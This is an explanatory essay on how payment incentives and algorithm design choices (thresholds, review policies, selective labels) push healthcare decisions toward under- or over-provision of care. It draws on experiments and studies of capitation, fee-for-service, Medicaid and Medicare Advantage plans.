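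A company's choice of cases to review can also favour one kind of error. Suppose an insurer pays nurses to check every approval above $5,000 but no refusals. The nurses can catch wrongful approvals but will never see a wrongful refusal. The policy seems sensible because reviews of expensive approvals are the most likely to pay for themselves. Checking only refusals would correct the opposite error and usually increase the insurer's spending.

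Targets for staff can have the same effect. Imagine software that estimates how many days of rehabilitation patients need. Out of 100 estimates, it gets 60 right, makes 20 too short and makes 20 too long. If staff can depart from the software freely, they may fix many of the 40 errors. But suppose their manager counts it against them only when they approve more days than the software estimated. They will still shorten the 20 stays that are too long, but they will hesitate to extend the 20 that are too short. The software has no bias in either direction, but the decisions do. (Pressure on staff to follow the software is a central allegation about nH Predict, which insurers have used to estimate how long patients need such care.)

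### The measure that picks the winner

Developers usually build several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. In the table above, each of the three models did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. A company that judged them by cost would keep the cost model, even though the top group under the chronic-conditions model had about 40 percent more of the active chronic conditions. The company would have compared the models fairly and consistently, but its choice of measure would have decided which one it kept.

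Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms, including the one in their study, by how well they predicted costs. *Nursing Process Data for Health Care Cost Prediction Using Machine Learning* (2026) similarly reports that researchers typically judge these systems by how much of the variation in costs they explain. A system in Spain explains about 31 percent of it.

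A conventional check of the measure may not reveal the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the cost-based algorithm would have passed standard tests of validity, since cost reliably measures how much care people use. The tests would not have shown that equally sick people do not receive equal care.

### Refusals that never count as errors

Once a system is in use, its decisions affect what data its developers can learn from. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) calls this one-sided feedback and gives the example of a bank, which finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it never learns when it has refused someone who would have repaid.

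An insurer has a similar problem with refusals that nobody appeals. Suppose its software receives 1,000 requests a year for a treatment from each of two groups. Members of group A have a 30 percent chance of needing it, and members of group B have a 55 percent chance. With a threshold of 40 percent, the software approves all of group B and refuses all of group A, including 300 people who need the treatment. If one in ten of those 300 appeals and wins, the insurer's records contain 30 errors, and the other 970 refusals look correct.

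The insurer then retrains the software on these records, and the new version can't tell the two groups apart. Of the 2,000 people, 850 (42.5 percent) needed the treatment, so the software should approve everyone. But the records show only 580 (29 percent) who needed it, 550 from group B and the 30 who appealed, so the software refuses everyone. It now wrongly refuses 850 people a year, of whom 85 appeal and win. As a result, only about 4 percent of its refusals are recorded as wrong, when 42.5 percent actually are.

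The damage in this example comes from counting every refusal without an appeal as correct, which readily leads retraining to confirm old refusals. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) identifies this practice as one of two ways a model can inherit the bias of earlier decisions. The other is to train it to predict the decisions themselves. If developers train the model on true outcomes, using only cases where those are available, the original bias can sometimes even reverse.

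Leaving refused cases out of the training data can also cause serious errors. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example with a very simple model. Everyone in a population should be approved, but the model approves only 10 percent. Every known outcome then matches the model's prediction, so retraining reinforces its rule. The model ends up as far from the correct one as its single adjustable number allows, and it still refuses the other 90 percent.

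One remedy is "reject inference", in which lenders fill in estimated outcomes for the applicants they refused. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this practice and warns that testing a model only on accepted cases can be highly misleading. Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume the worst about the missing outcomes, within limits the developer considers plausible. In a lending simulation, their method came close to the results of training on everyone's outcomes.

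An insurer could get better information by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of refusals. It would have to pay for the reviews and then, very often, for the care the doctors found necessary.

### Selling different mistakes to different buyers

In the cases so far, the deployer has adjusted a system to favor its own income, but a developer may do this for the deployer in advance because such systems sell. *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (Kumar, 2025) models two vendors whose products make different mixes of mistakes. Buyers differ in which of two kinds of mistake they mostly care about, and each buys the product with the lowest total of price and expected losses from errors.

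Suppose the products approve or refuse care. Vendor A's error rate is 20 percent for each of under-provision and over-provision. Vendor B's is 30 percent for under-provision and 10 percent for over-provision. A buyer who cares about only one kind of error loses $1 for each percentage point of it. By Kumar's formulas, both vendors charge $10 and each gets half the market, so each vendor's revenue averages $5 per buyer across the whole market.

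Vendor A can now cut one of its error rates from 20 to 15 percent. If it cuts under-provision, where it is already ahead, it can raise its price to $13.33, and its revenue rises to $7.11 per buyer. If it instead cuts over-provision, its product's main weakness, it gains customers, but the products become more alike and competition forces its price down to $8.33. Its revenue then falls to $4.63 per buyer.

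Kumar concludes that each vendor should further reduce the kind of error on which it already outperforms its rival. Prices then rise and buyers as a group are worse off, although the vendors gain more than the buyers lose. The model is not based on data, and it assumes that there are exactly two vendors and that every buyer purchases from one of them. Real products often let the buyer adjust the threshold, which reduces the need for separate products.

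Patients are not buyers in this market. If the buyers are insurers and hospitals, what they will pay to avoid an error depends on how much it costs them, which depends on how they earn their income. A vendor could therefore specialise in preventing the errors that insurers most want to avoid without ever discussing payment rules.

### Working back from a threshold

An outsider can often work out how a deployer weighs the two kinds of mistake without knowing its motives. At the threshold t, the expected costs of saying yes and saying no are equal. A no is wrong with probability t, and a yes is wrong with probability 1 − t. So

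t × (cost of an under-provision error) = (1 − t) × (cost of an over-provision error)

and the first cost divided by the second is (1 − t)/t. The dental practice that recommended crowns above 40 percent acted as if a missed crown were 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary one. The insurer with a threshold of 80 percent acted as if an unnecessary crown were four times as bad as a missed one. In the treatment example, the capitated doctor's threshold of 70 percent implies a ratio of about 0.43. This ratio is a compact description of the effective objective. Autor and colleagues use related mathematics to recover a model's implicit preferences from its predictions.

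The calculation works only with true probabilities. If a developer used the 99-to-1 weights in training, a threshold of 50 percent on the model's scores corresponds to a true probability of 1 percent. An auditor who treated the score as a true probability would conclude that the deployer considered both mistakes equally bad, when it actually considered one 99 times as bad as the other.

If the company keeps its threshold secret, independent doctors can estimate it by examining cases that the company only just approved or refused. If about 70 percent of these patients needed the treatment, the threshold is about 70 percent. Using all the refusals instead would make the estimate too low. In the capitation example, only 35 percent of refused patients needed the treatment, because many had almost no chance of needing it. Taking 35 percent as the threshold would give a ratio of about 1.9, and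 the auditor would wrongly conclude that the doctor was more worried about under-provision than over-provision.

We also can't tell from the ratio whether a high threshold was set selfishly, since the efficient threshold in the treatment example was 40 percent. The doctors still have to judge need itself, whatever outcome the model predicts. The hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study applied the same cut-off to everyone's predicted costs, but Black patients at that cut-off had, on average, one more chronic illness than White patients.

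## How do doctors' decisions change when they are paid per service or per patient?

Counting a doctor's errors requires knowing what each patient needed, which medical records rarely show. Economists can avoid this problem in laboratory experiments by deciding in advance how much care would be best for each imaginary patient, then changing only the payment. Studies of working doctors lack that benchmark, but they show how doctors respond when the patients and incomes are real.

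### An experiment with a known right answer

Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues asked 42 medical students in Bonn to play doctors. They randomly assigned 20 to be paid per service (fee-for-service) and 22 to be paid per patient (capitation). Each student chose 0 to 10 services for each of the same 15 imaginary patients. The best quantity was three services for five of the patients, five for another five, and seven for the rest. Students could see which quantity was best for each patient, because the screen showed their own profit and the patient's benefit, both in money, for every possible choice.

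To give the students a reason to care about imaginary patients, the researchers donated the total benefit to a charity that treats eye disease. The donation came to €273.68, enough for about nine cataract operations in Zimbabwe, and a participant watched the experimenter post the cheque. The students earned about €7 each for a session of 30 to 40 minutes.

Under fee-for-service, a student's payment rose with each service, while under capitation it was a fixed 12 "Taler" (60 cents) per patient. Services cost the student the same to provide under both schemes. A student interested only in profit would have provided no services under capitation. Under fee-for-service, the same student would have provided ten services to each of 12 patients and five to each of the other three, for whose illness the fees were too low to make further services profitable. That is an average of nine services per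 patient. Patients would have benefited most from an average of five.

On average, the students provided 6.6 services per patient under fee-for-service, which was 1.6 too many, and 4.4 under capitation, which was 0.6 too few. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. But the gap of 2.2 services between the two schemes is about a quarter of what it would have been if the students had sought only profit. Only 8 percent of choices earned the highest possible profit, and no student made the most profitable choice every time.

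For the three patients with the poorly paid illness, students paid by fee-for-service earned the most by providing five services. All of them provided exactly five to the patient who needed five. The patient who needed seven received too few on average, even though fee-for-service is supposed to lead to too many, and a sixth service would have lowered the student's profit. So the students were responding to the profit on the next service, as the threshold formula predicts, and not to a general belief that doctors who charge fees should do more.

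### Patients with high and low needs

The next table shows the average number of services for each group of patients and the share of the best possible benefit that the patients lost.

| Services needed | Provided under fee-for-service | Provided under capitation | Benefit lost under fee-for-service | Benefit lost under capitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.96 | 3.11 | 15% | 7% |
| 5 | 6.68 | 4.55 | 9% | 15% |
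| 7 | 7.16 | 5.54 | 6% | 17% |

Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues concluded that patients with low needs do better under capitation and those with high needs under fee-for-service. The evidence for low-need patients is strong. High-need patients lost 6 percent under fee-for-service and 17 percent under capitation, but the students varied so much that chance could explain the difference (p = 0.18).

The experiment's design also explains part of the pattern. A patient who needed seven services could receive at most three extra, because the maximum was ten, and receiving all three cut the patient's benefit from 9.45 Taler to 3. A low-need patient who received ten services still kept 6.5 Taler out of 10. Under capitation, a low-need patient could miss at most three needed services.

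This pattern doesn't show up in the averages. Overall, patients lost about 10 percent of their possible benefit under fee-for-service and 13 percent under capitation, a small difference. A payer would have spent 16 percent more under fee-for-service. Whether capitation is the better bargain depends on how much weight we give to the patients with the greatest needs, a question the researchers left to politicians.

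### How much the students cared about patients

The students strayed further from the best quantity under fee-for-service than under capitation, but this doesn't show that fees distort decisions more, because the two schemes gave them very different incentives. For a patient who needed five services and had an illness that paid well, raising the number from five to ten under fee-for-service increased the student's profit from 5.1 to 13 Taler and reduced the patient's benefit by 2.5 out of a possible 10. Under capitation, cutting the number from five to zero increased the student's profit by only 2.5 Taler and eliminated the patient's benefit entirely.

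A student who valued profit and patient benefit equally, with an α of 1, would have given this patient ten services under fee-for-service and five under capitation. To choose five under fee-for-service, a student needed an α above 4.6, because the sixth service added 2.3 Taler to profit and reduced the patient's benefit by only 0.5. Under capitation, an α of just over 0.3 was enough. The same student could therefore look greedy under fee-for-service and devoted under capitation. The sizes of the two errors depend on the fees the researchers chose, so comparing them can't show which scheme is worse in general.

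The students also differed widely, with individual averages ranging from 5 to 8.5 services under fee-for-service and from 2.1 to 6 under capitation. Two students under fee-for-service and four under capitation gave every patient exactly the best quantity. One student under capitation averaged six services, which was more than the patients needed and reduced the student's own profit. Godager and Wiesen, quoted by The Incidental Economist, estimated from these choices that besides the 26 percent of students who put their own profit first, 29 percent gave profit and patient benefit equal weight and 44 percent gave patient benefit more.

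Medical students may not behave like practising doctors. In a separate comparison, Hennig-Schmidt and Wiesen found medical students significantly less interested in profit than other students, so experiments on students in general probably exaggerate how strongly doctors respond to payment. But *The formation of physician altruism* (Attema, Galizzi and colleagues, 2021) estimated the altruism of 733 German medical students at different stages of their studies and found it highest among first-year students and lower among those further on. If the decline continues after graduation, working doctors would respond to payment more strongly than the students in Bonn did.

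Working doctors also have far more than €7 at stake, and they rarely know exactly how much another service will help a patient. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues accept that their experiment supports only qualitative conclusions about real clinics. The experiment gives good evidence for the direction of the bias, but estimates of its size have to come from real practices.

### Copenhagen's switch from capitation to fees

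Until October 1987, general practitioners in the city of Copenhagen received a fixed sum per patient. They then moved to the contract that doctors in the surrounding county already had, which combined a fixed sum with fees. Jensen (2009), in *Starve the Doctor*, reports that fees made up two-thirds of payment under this contract, with separate rates for 4 types of consultation, 39 medical services and 37 laboratory tests.

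*Changing remuneration systems* (Krasnik, Groenewegen and colleagues, 1990) compared doctors in the city and the county before and after the switch. The doctors recorded a week of their work in March 1987, March 1988 and November 1988. By November 1988, the city's doctors were providing 95 percent more of the treatments that now earned a fee, and 60 percent more of the diagnostic services. In the county, where the contract hadn't changed, the increases were 15 and 8 percent.

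The number of consultations and prescription renewals in the city rose by 12 percent at first but fell back to 4 percent above its starting point, the same as in the county. The doctors were therefore doing more for each patient who contacted them. Since consultations also earned fees, the small final increase is some evidence of restraint, although patients decide when to call a doctor and doctors have limited time.

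The city's doctors also referred patients to specialists 23 percent less often and to hospitals 32 percent less often. Under capitation, referring a patient to a specialist saved the doctor work without reducing the doctor's income, but under the new contract it could mean giving up a fee. Some of the extra treatments therefore probably replaced care that patients would have received elsewhere, so the 95 percent increase overstates how much more care they received in total. Nobody measured what the patients needed, so we also don't know how much of the extra care was unnecessary. The old contract may have led doctors to refer patients elsewhere more than it led them to leave patients untreated.

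The results come from 71 of the city's 265 doctors, all volunteers who recorded their own work. Krasnik and colleagues suspected that the doctors were aiming for a "target income" rather than the highest income they could get. Jensen found that the city's doctors had earned about 7.7 percent less than the county's before the reform and that the gap then narrowed. This fits a target income, but incomes would also have risen if the doctors had simply wanted more money.

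If capitation led doctors to provide too little care, some patients should have been worse off under it. Jensen looked for this in the records of firstborn babies from 1982 to 1992, again using the county for comparison. Under capitation, babies weighed 1.5 percent less and were 39.4 percent more likely to be born prematurely. These effects were almost entirely among babies whose mothers were under 27.

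These findings suggest that fees can lead doctors to provide care that patients need, but the effect on early births is surprisingly large given that general practitioners provided only part of the care. Pregnant women had a right to three visits to a doctor and five to a midwife, and hospitals carried out nearly all the ultrasound scans. The reform also raised the city doctors' relative incomes, and better-paid doctors might have given better care under any contract.

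### A change in Medicare's fees

Medicare adjusts its fees to local costs. In 1997 it merged 210 payment areas into 89, which raised fees in some counties and lowered them in others for administrative reasons. The typical change was less than 2 percent. In *Do Physicians’ Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, Clemens and Gottlieb (2014) studied how doctors responded, using claims from 1993 to 2005 for a random 5 percent of Medicare patients.

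On average, a 2 percent increase in fees led to a 3 percent increase in care. The increase took several years to build up, and before the merger, care showed no sign of growing faster in the areas that gained from it. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the long-run estimate is only weakly significant. The evidence is much clearer for the third and fourth years, when a 2 percent increase in fees led to about 4 percent more care.

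The amount of care changed by a larger percentage than the fee, but by a smaller percentage than the doctor's net pay. Clemens and Gottlieb put the doctor's own work at 40 percent of the cost of a typical service, with staff, rent and other expenses making up the rest. A 1 percent rise in the fee therefore raises the doctor's net pay by about 2.5 percent. Doctors provide about 0.6 percent more care for each 1 percent rise in net pay, which seems to leave more room for concern about patients than a comparison with the fee suggests.

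Elective procedures, such as cataract surgery, accounted for about one-third of all care but two-thirds of the response to fee changes. Cancer procedures and dialysis changed little. Among patients with broken hips, higher fees affected the number of office visits but not the chance of a repair operation. The threshold model predicts this pattern for doctors with a positive α. Almost everyone with a broken hip clearly needs the repair and nobody else does, so few patients are close enough to the threshold for a small change in payment to matter. Many people with slightly cloudy vision might benefit a little from surgery, so the fee can affect whether doctors operate.

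Concern for patients could explain this restraint, but so could self-interest. Even a selfish surgeon wouldn't operate on unbroken hips, because lawsuits and horrified colleagues would soon follow. As with companies, the α that we infer from doctors' behaviour includes everything that deters them from harming patients.

Doctors who were not radiologists provided only 13 percent of the MRI scans but seem to have accounted for most of the increase, although these estimates are imprecise. A non-radiologist who owns a scanner can order a scan and collect the fee, while a radiologist usually depends on another doctor to send the patient. Payment may therefore affect decisions most when the person who makes them also earns the money.

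Clemens and Gottlieb also found that, among patients with heart disease, higher fees increased care but had no detectable effect on deaths, hospital stays or heart attacks. This is consistent with over-provision, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

The study also bears on whether doctors aim for a target income. If they do, they should respond to a fee cut by providing more care. US budget officials have assumed that such increases offset 30 to 50 percent of the savings from a cut. Clemens and Gottlieb found that, overall, care for Medicare patients moved in the same direction as fees. But they couldn't tell whether doctors respond differently to cuts and increases, or whether doctors made time for Medicare patients by doing less for privately insured ones. Because all the doctors in the study remained under fee-for-service, it can't show what happens when doctors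 move to capitation.

### Reversals and conflicting results

If payment causes the bias, the bias should reverse when the incentive does. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues describe a British study of family doctors who could choose to manage a budget for their patients' hospital care and keep any surplus for their practices. Before joining the scheme, the doctors used more hospital care, which increased the budget they would receive. After joining, they used less. The same doctors leaned toward opposite errors within a few years, as their interests changed. In Quebec, doctors who moved from fees to a base wage plus smaller fees provided fewer services and spent more time on each one.

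Salaried doctors also change how they work when they start to earn fees. The Incidental Economist's *Physician compensation* quotes a study of 59 doctors at a network of primary care clinics that cut their salaries and began paying them for each visit and for certain procedures. The doctors increased their visits by 11 to 61 percent, partly by working more days. A $5 bonus for each eligible procedure was enough to raise procedures to the maximum the clinics would pay for. The patients' characteristics hadn't changed, so greater need is an unlikely explanation.

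Doctors often choose how they are paid, and those who like to provide many services may prefer fees, which could make the effect of fees look larger than it is. A Canadian study that accounted for such choices still found that fee-for-service led doctors to see more patients, but random assignment is a better safeguard against this bias. A 2000 review by Gosden and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, looked mainly for randomised trials and for before-and-after studies with a comparison group. According to Jensen, only four studies qualified, and all four concluded that doctors provide less care under fixed payments than under fees or bonuses.

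Healthcare Economist lists four such studies. One is the Copenhagen study, and another is a 1987 trial by Hickson, Altemeier and Perrin that randomly assigned doctors in training to a salary or to fees. The list also includes a finding that patients under capitation were less likely than those under fee-for-service to receive the recommended number of visits. This is stronger evidence of under-provision than a fall in visits alone, because the recommended number doesn't depend on how the doctor is paid.

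Not all of the studies agree. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues report that one of the listed studies, from Ontario, found no difference in hospital use between patients whose doctors were paid per patient and those whose doctors were paid per service. They also cite research from Norway in which payment had only a small effect once the researchers accounted for differences between doctors and between patients. Four studies from different health systems make the direction of the effect credible, but they are a poor basis for predicting its size elsewhere.

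Payment is only one influence on doctors' decisions. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2025) reviewed research on why doctors treat similar patients differently and found that training, experience, colleagues and lack of time matter. If doctors' concern for patients varies as much as it did among the students in Bonn, studies could also disagree because some included doctors who cared more about their patients than others did.

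## Do health plans paid a fixed sum cut needed care or only waste?

A health plan paid a fixed sum per member keeps what it doesn't spend on care, so it has the same reason to do less as a doctor paid this way, and more ways to do it. It can require prior authorization, contract with fewer specialists or hire doctors who rarely send patients to hospital. Even if such plans deliver less care, as critics often argue, they may be cutting only waste, so critics can't conclude from this alone that members go without care they need.

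In the earlier threshold example, a move from fee-for-service to capitation ends treatment for everyone with less than a 70 percent chance of needing it. Of these patients, only those with a chance above 40 percent lose more than their treatment would have cost. To judge a fall in the amount of care, researchers therefore have to find out which patients lost it and what happened to them.

Researchers also have to make sure that the plan caused the fall in care. People usually choose their own plans, and those who expect to need little care may choose differently from those who are ill. The best studies avoid this problem by assigning people to plans at random.

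### A trial of prepaid care in Seattle

The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, a large American trial of the 1970s and early 1980s, is best known for testing how people respond to paying part of their medical bills. In Seattle it also tested capitation, using the Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound, a health maintenance organisation (HMO). An HMO receives a fixed sum for each member and provides care through its own or contracted doctors. Manning, Leibowitz and colleagues (1984), in *A Controlled Trial of the Effect of a Prepaid Group Practice*, randomly assigned 1,149 people to the Cooperative and 431 to fee-for-service doctors of their own choice. Care was free for both groups.

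Members of the Cooperative went into hospital about 40 percent less often than the fee-for-service patients, and their care cost about 25 percent less overall. They saw doctors outside hospital about as often. They made more preventive visits, but the researchers concluded that these did not explain the lower admission rate. Another 733 people who already belonged to the Cooperative used about as much care as those newly assigned to it, which suggests that its low costs did not come from attracting unusually healthy members.

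So the first claim holds in Seattle. On the second, *Comparison of Health Outcomes at Health Maintenance Organization* (Ware, Brook and Rogers, 1986) followed 1,673 people aged 14 to 61 for three or five years. Those who were healthy and not poor at the start were not measurably harmed at the Cooperative. People with high incomes and existing health problems did better there than under free fee-for-service care, with improved cholesterol and better ratings of their general health.

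People with low incomes and existing health problems did worse in an HMO. They spent more days in bed because of illness and reported more serious symptoms than similar people with free fee-for-service care. They also had a higher risk of dying than people who paid part of their fee-for-service bills. In *Health Outcomes for Adults in Prepaid and Fee-for-Service Systems of Care*, Ware, Brook and colleagues (1987) recommended encouraging people who were not poor to join HMOs, but concluded that poor people with health problems appeared to be worse off in one. For children, Valdez, Ware and Manning (1989) found no difference in total spending and no strong case for or against prepaid care.

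A large share of hospital admissions among better-off adults in Seattle seems to have been unnecessary, or at least replaceable. The harm to poor, sick people is less certain because dividing 1,673 people by income and initial health leaves small groups, and comparing several groups on several measures will produce some differences by chance.

The trial compared two ways of organising medicine as well as two ways of paying for it. Manning and colleagues attributed the lower use to a style of practice that relied much less on hospitals, so another organisation paid the same fixed sum might have cut something else.

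### Chronically ill patients in three cities

The Medical Outcomes Study added evidence for the finding about poor patients. Ware and other researchers at the New England Medical Center followed 2,235 people with diabetes, high blood pressure, heart problems and other chronic illnesses in Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles from 1986 to 1990. The patients answered 36 questions about their health at the beginning and end of the study.

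According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ill Elderly and Poor Fare Worse in HMOs, Study Says* (1996), 54 percent of patients aged 65 and over in HMOs reported that their health had declined, compared with 28 percent under fee-for-service. The figures were 33 percent in HMOs and 5 percent under fee-for-service among poor patients, and 68 and 27 percent among patients who were both elderly and poor. As in Seattle, most other people did at least as well in HMOs as under fee-for-service.

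These patients weren't assigned to their insurance, so those in HMOs may have differed from the others from the start. If healthier people tend to join HMOs, that should make HMOs look better, so it can't easily explain why their patients did worse. But the researchers were measuring change, and people who start out healthier have more room to decline. An HMO trade group objected that the researchers should have used medical evaluations as well as questionnaires, and that HMOs had improved since 1990. Ware replied that the pressure on HMOs to cut costs was only beginning in 1990. A study in the same issue of the medical journal found that people with rheumatoid arthritis in Northern California did equally well under both kinds of insurance.

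Ware did not claim to know why the HMO patients had done worse. The elderly and poor patients among them were less likely to enter hospital or see specialists, and their doctors spent less time with them. Patients with diabetes were more than twice as likely to see an endocrinologist, the relevant specialist, if they had traditional insurance. These findings are consistent with HMOs providing too little care, but it would take a randomised trial to show that the missing visits caused the decline in patients' health.

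### Ten plans with the same kind of payment

Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, has since provided much larger experiments, because states often assign people to a plan at random if they don't choose one. *What Difference Does a Health Plan Make?* (Geruso, Layton and Wallace, 2023) used this random assignment to compare ten private plans in New York City, all of which were paid a fixed sum per member and charged members nothing for care. Being in the lowest-spending plan rather than the highest-spending one reduced spending on the same person by at least 25 percent.

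In the 2020 working paper, which covers nearly 70,000 people, Geruso and colleagues found that the cheaper plans provided less of almost everything, from hospital admissions to dental care. The plans did not pay lower prices for that care. Their members were less likely to receive several recommended tests, including blood sugar checks and screening for cervical cancer, so the plans did not cut only waste. Low-value services, such as scans for uncomplicated headaches, did not clearly fall, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real reduction.

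Members of the low-spending plans saw primary care doctors as often as other people, but they used less of most drugs for chronic conditions. They were also 15 percent more likely than members of medium-spending plans to have a hospital stay that good earlier care might have prevented. This higher rate is the best evidence that at least some of the missing care was needed.

The comparison shows that plans under the same payment rule can behave very differently, but because all ten plans received capitation, it can't show what capitation does relative to fees. The plans may have put different weights on patient benefit (α in the threshold formula). The cheaper plans were disproportionately for-profit, but they also tended to offer a narrower choice of doctors, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. They suspected that prior authorization and similar restrictions explained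 much of the difference, but had no data on requests that never became claims.

People assigned to plans that spent less were more likely to switch, so members seem to have noticed the difference. A plan that spent 10 percent more had about a 41 percent larger share of the members who chose their own plan. Competition therefore gives a plan some business reason to provide care. But Shepard and Wallace (2026) point out in *Understanding Medicaid Managed Care* that a plan may gain by losing members who are ill and unprofitable.

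### When Louisiana's plans began paying for drugs

The evidence from Louisiana, unlike that from New York, compares capitated plans with fee-for-service payment. In 2012 the state randomly assigned nearly 100,000 Medicaid members either to capitated private plans or to a system in which the state paid directly for most care. In *The Private Provision of Public Services*, Agafiev Macambira, Geruso and colleagues (2026) found that the private plans reduced spending on care by 5.6 percent. That is much less than the gap between the cheapest and most expensive capitated plans in New York.

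For the first nine months, the state still paid for everyone's drugs. It then made the private plans pay for their own members' drugs, and *Privatizing Medicaid* (American Economic Association, 2026) reports that drug spending in those plans fell by 25 percent. The members were the same people and only the payer had changed, so this is unusually good evidence that the change in payment caused the drop.

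Private plans' savings on prescription drugs are the clearest case of a cut that did little harm. Members filled about as many prescriptions but received more generics and other cheap alternatives. The plans refused claims at the pharmacy, where the patient still had a chance to get a cheaper drug. The public system refused claims more often but didn't target its refusals in a way that saved money.

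Agafiev Macambira and colleagues tracked what happened in the week after a private plan refused to pay for a drug. In 66 percent of cases, the plan then paid for the same drug in the same quantity, so the refusal had been a matter of paperwork. It paid for a different quantity in 5 percent of cases and a different drug in 7 percent. In the remaining 22 percent, no payment followed. Some of those patients may have paid for the drug themselves or obtained it later, but others probably went without. A simple count of refusals would have greatly exaggerated how many patients went without.

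The private plans did less well with other care. According to Layton, Maestas and Shepard (2025), in *The Economics of Medicaid*, the plans saved little on it, and their members had less access to primary care and made 14 percent more avoidable emergency visits. Members were also about three times as likely to switch. Among children, low-value care did not measurably fall, but the share who used asthma medicine in a year fell by about 6 percent. The researchers concluded that the drug restrictions caused no detectable loss of quality, and children may have missed the medicine because they saw a doctor less often, but the asthma figure is still a reason for some caution about that conclusion.

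The average member in the study was nine years old, and just 5 percent were adults. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the older population that Louisiana's Medicaid programme covered by the end of 2016, the estimates became too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

Spending less on care also doesn't necessarily reduce costs for taxpayers. Shepard and Wallace report that studies generally find government spending stays the same or rises when private plans take over Medicaid. The plans may keep the savings as profit or spend them on administration. This weakens the economic case for withholding care from people with, say, a 25 percent chance of needing it, since they lose some health and the public may gain nothing.

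### What prior authorization removes

Medicare randomly assigns many of its low-income members to a default drug plan, and these plans differ in which drugs require prior authorization. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues, 2023) found that requiring prior authorization for a drug reduced its use by about 27 percent. Roughly half of the people deterred took a related drug instead, and the other half took none. The restrictions saved about $96 per person per year in drug spending and added about $10 in paperwork costs.

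The people who switched may have lost little, but it is harder to know whether the others needed the drug. The researchers inferred from people's choices that the savings probably exceeded what patients would have paid for the drugs they lost. But these patients were poor, so what they would pay may understate how much they needed the drugs.

A plan that covers only drugs doesn't pay the hospital bill if someone goes without a drug and ends up in hospital. A Medicare Advantage plan that covers both drugs and hospital care should be more careful about refusing drugs. Agafiev Macambira and colleagues cite an estimate by Starc and Town that every extra dollar such plans spend on drugs reduces their other medical spending by about 27 cents. The plan is still about 73 cents worse off on average, so the saving weakens the incentive to refuse drugs but does not remove it.

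The US health department's inspector general examined need more directly in a 2022 report on Medicare Advantage. Reviewers randomly sampled 250 refused requests for prior authorization and 250 refused payments from 15 of the largest companies, all from one week in June 2019. Of the refused requests, 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules, so original Medicare would probably have covered the care. Some plans had applied criteria that were not in Medicare's rules, and others had asked for documents they did not need. Of the refused payments, 18 percent met the rules, but in those cases the patient had usually received the care already and the loss fell mainly on the doctor or hospital.

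Medicare Advantage plans must cover the services that original Medicare covers, so by the standard the plans had agreed to, the 13 percent of refused requests that met the rules were under-provision errors and the other 87 percent were not. Because the reviewers looked only at refusals, they could not say whether plans more often refused care that met the rules or approved care that didn't. They also could not count the requests that doctors never made because they expected a refusal, or show what happened to patients' health.

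### Healthier members and the record of Medicare Advantage

Comparisons of Medicare Advantage with original Medicare are harder to interpret because people choose between them. Suppose that healthy people have a 5 percent chance of a hospital stay each year and sick people a 25 percent chance. If 80 percent of a plan's members are healthy, compared with 60 percent of people in original Medicare, the admission rate will be 9 percent in the plan and 13 percent in original Medicare. The plan will appear to have cut admissions by almost a third even though it had no effect on them.

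Researchers usually try to correct for this by comparing people with the same recorded diagnoses. But risk adjustment gives Medicare Advantage plans a reason to record more diagnoses. If a plan with 1,000 members records 100 of its 800 healthy members as sick, its 300 "sick" members will have an average risk of hospitalization of about 18 percent instead of 25. The plan will then seem good at keeping sick people out of hospital.

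Louisiana shows how much difference this problem can make, because many people there chose their own plan. The table gives two estimates of the effect of private plans on children. The first relies on random assignment, and the second is an ordinary comparison that includes children whose families chose their plan.

| Effect of private plans on children | Random assignment | Ordinary comparison |
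|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on care | −$96 | −$266 |
| Had access to primary care | −2.1 points | −4.8 points |
| Had a yearly check-up | −0.6 points (could be chance) | −3.9 points |
| Made an avoidable emergency visit | +1.2 points | +0.9 points |

The ordinary comparison nearly triples the apparent saving. It also makes the private plans look much worse at providing check-ups, presumably because families who use little care of any kind were more likely to choose them. Selection can therefore exaggerate both the savings from capitation and the care that members lose.

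Some comparisons within Medicare Advantage favour capitation. Plans pay some medical groups a fixed sum for certain patients and fees for the rest. The fixed-sum patients have somewhat fewer hospital admissions and emergency visits. Since the same doctors treat both, differences in skill can't explain this, but differences between the patients might.

Comparisons with original Medicare offer only weak evidence that plans target waste. Geruso and colleagues cite research by Curto and others in which Medicare Advantage plans spent less mainly by reducing care across the board. *Trends in Use of Low-Value Care* compared similar people in the two programmes and found no significant difference on most measures of low-value care. On the rest, Medicare Advantage did worse. Among people with high blood pressure, heart failure or kidney disease, 12.9 percent of Medicare Advantage members took a type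 of painkiller that can be dangerous for them, compared with 10.0 percent in original Medicare. These painkillers are often cheap, and capitation gives a plan little financial reason to limit cheap care, even if it is useless or harmful.

Fewer avoidable hospital stays would be better evidence, because they would suggest that a plan had kept its members healthier. *Evaluation of Potentially Avoidable Acute Care Utilization* describes earlier findings on this as mixed. It also raises the possibility that plans have moved some patients from inpatient status to observation or sent them home from the emergency department, which would reduce admissions without improving anyone's health.

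Mortality also differs meaningfully between Medicare Advantage plans, according to a study of plan closures by Abaluck and colleagues, which Shepard and Wallace cite. The study found that people gave these differences little weight when choosing a plan. Members can tell whether it is easy to see a doctor, but they can't easily tell whether their plan makes them more likely to die, so competition probably does little to correct the most serious errors.

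### Which patients bear the errors

Cuts did least harm where there was a cheap substitute, such as a generic drug for a branded one, or where people were healthy and well-off enough to manage with less hospital care. Failures to provide needed care seem to affect mainly people who are already ill, especially those who are also poor. They need approval for care more often, and may find it harder to contest a refusal or pay for the care themselves.

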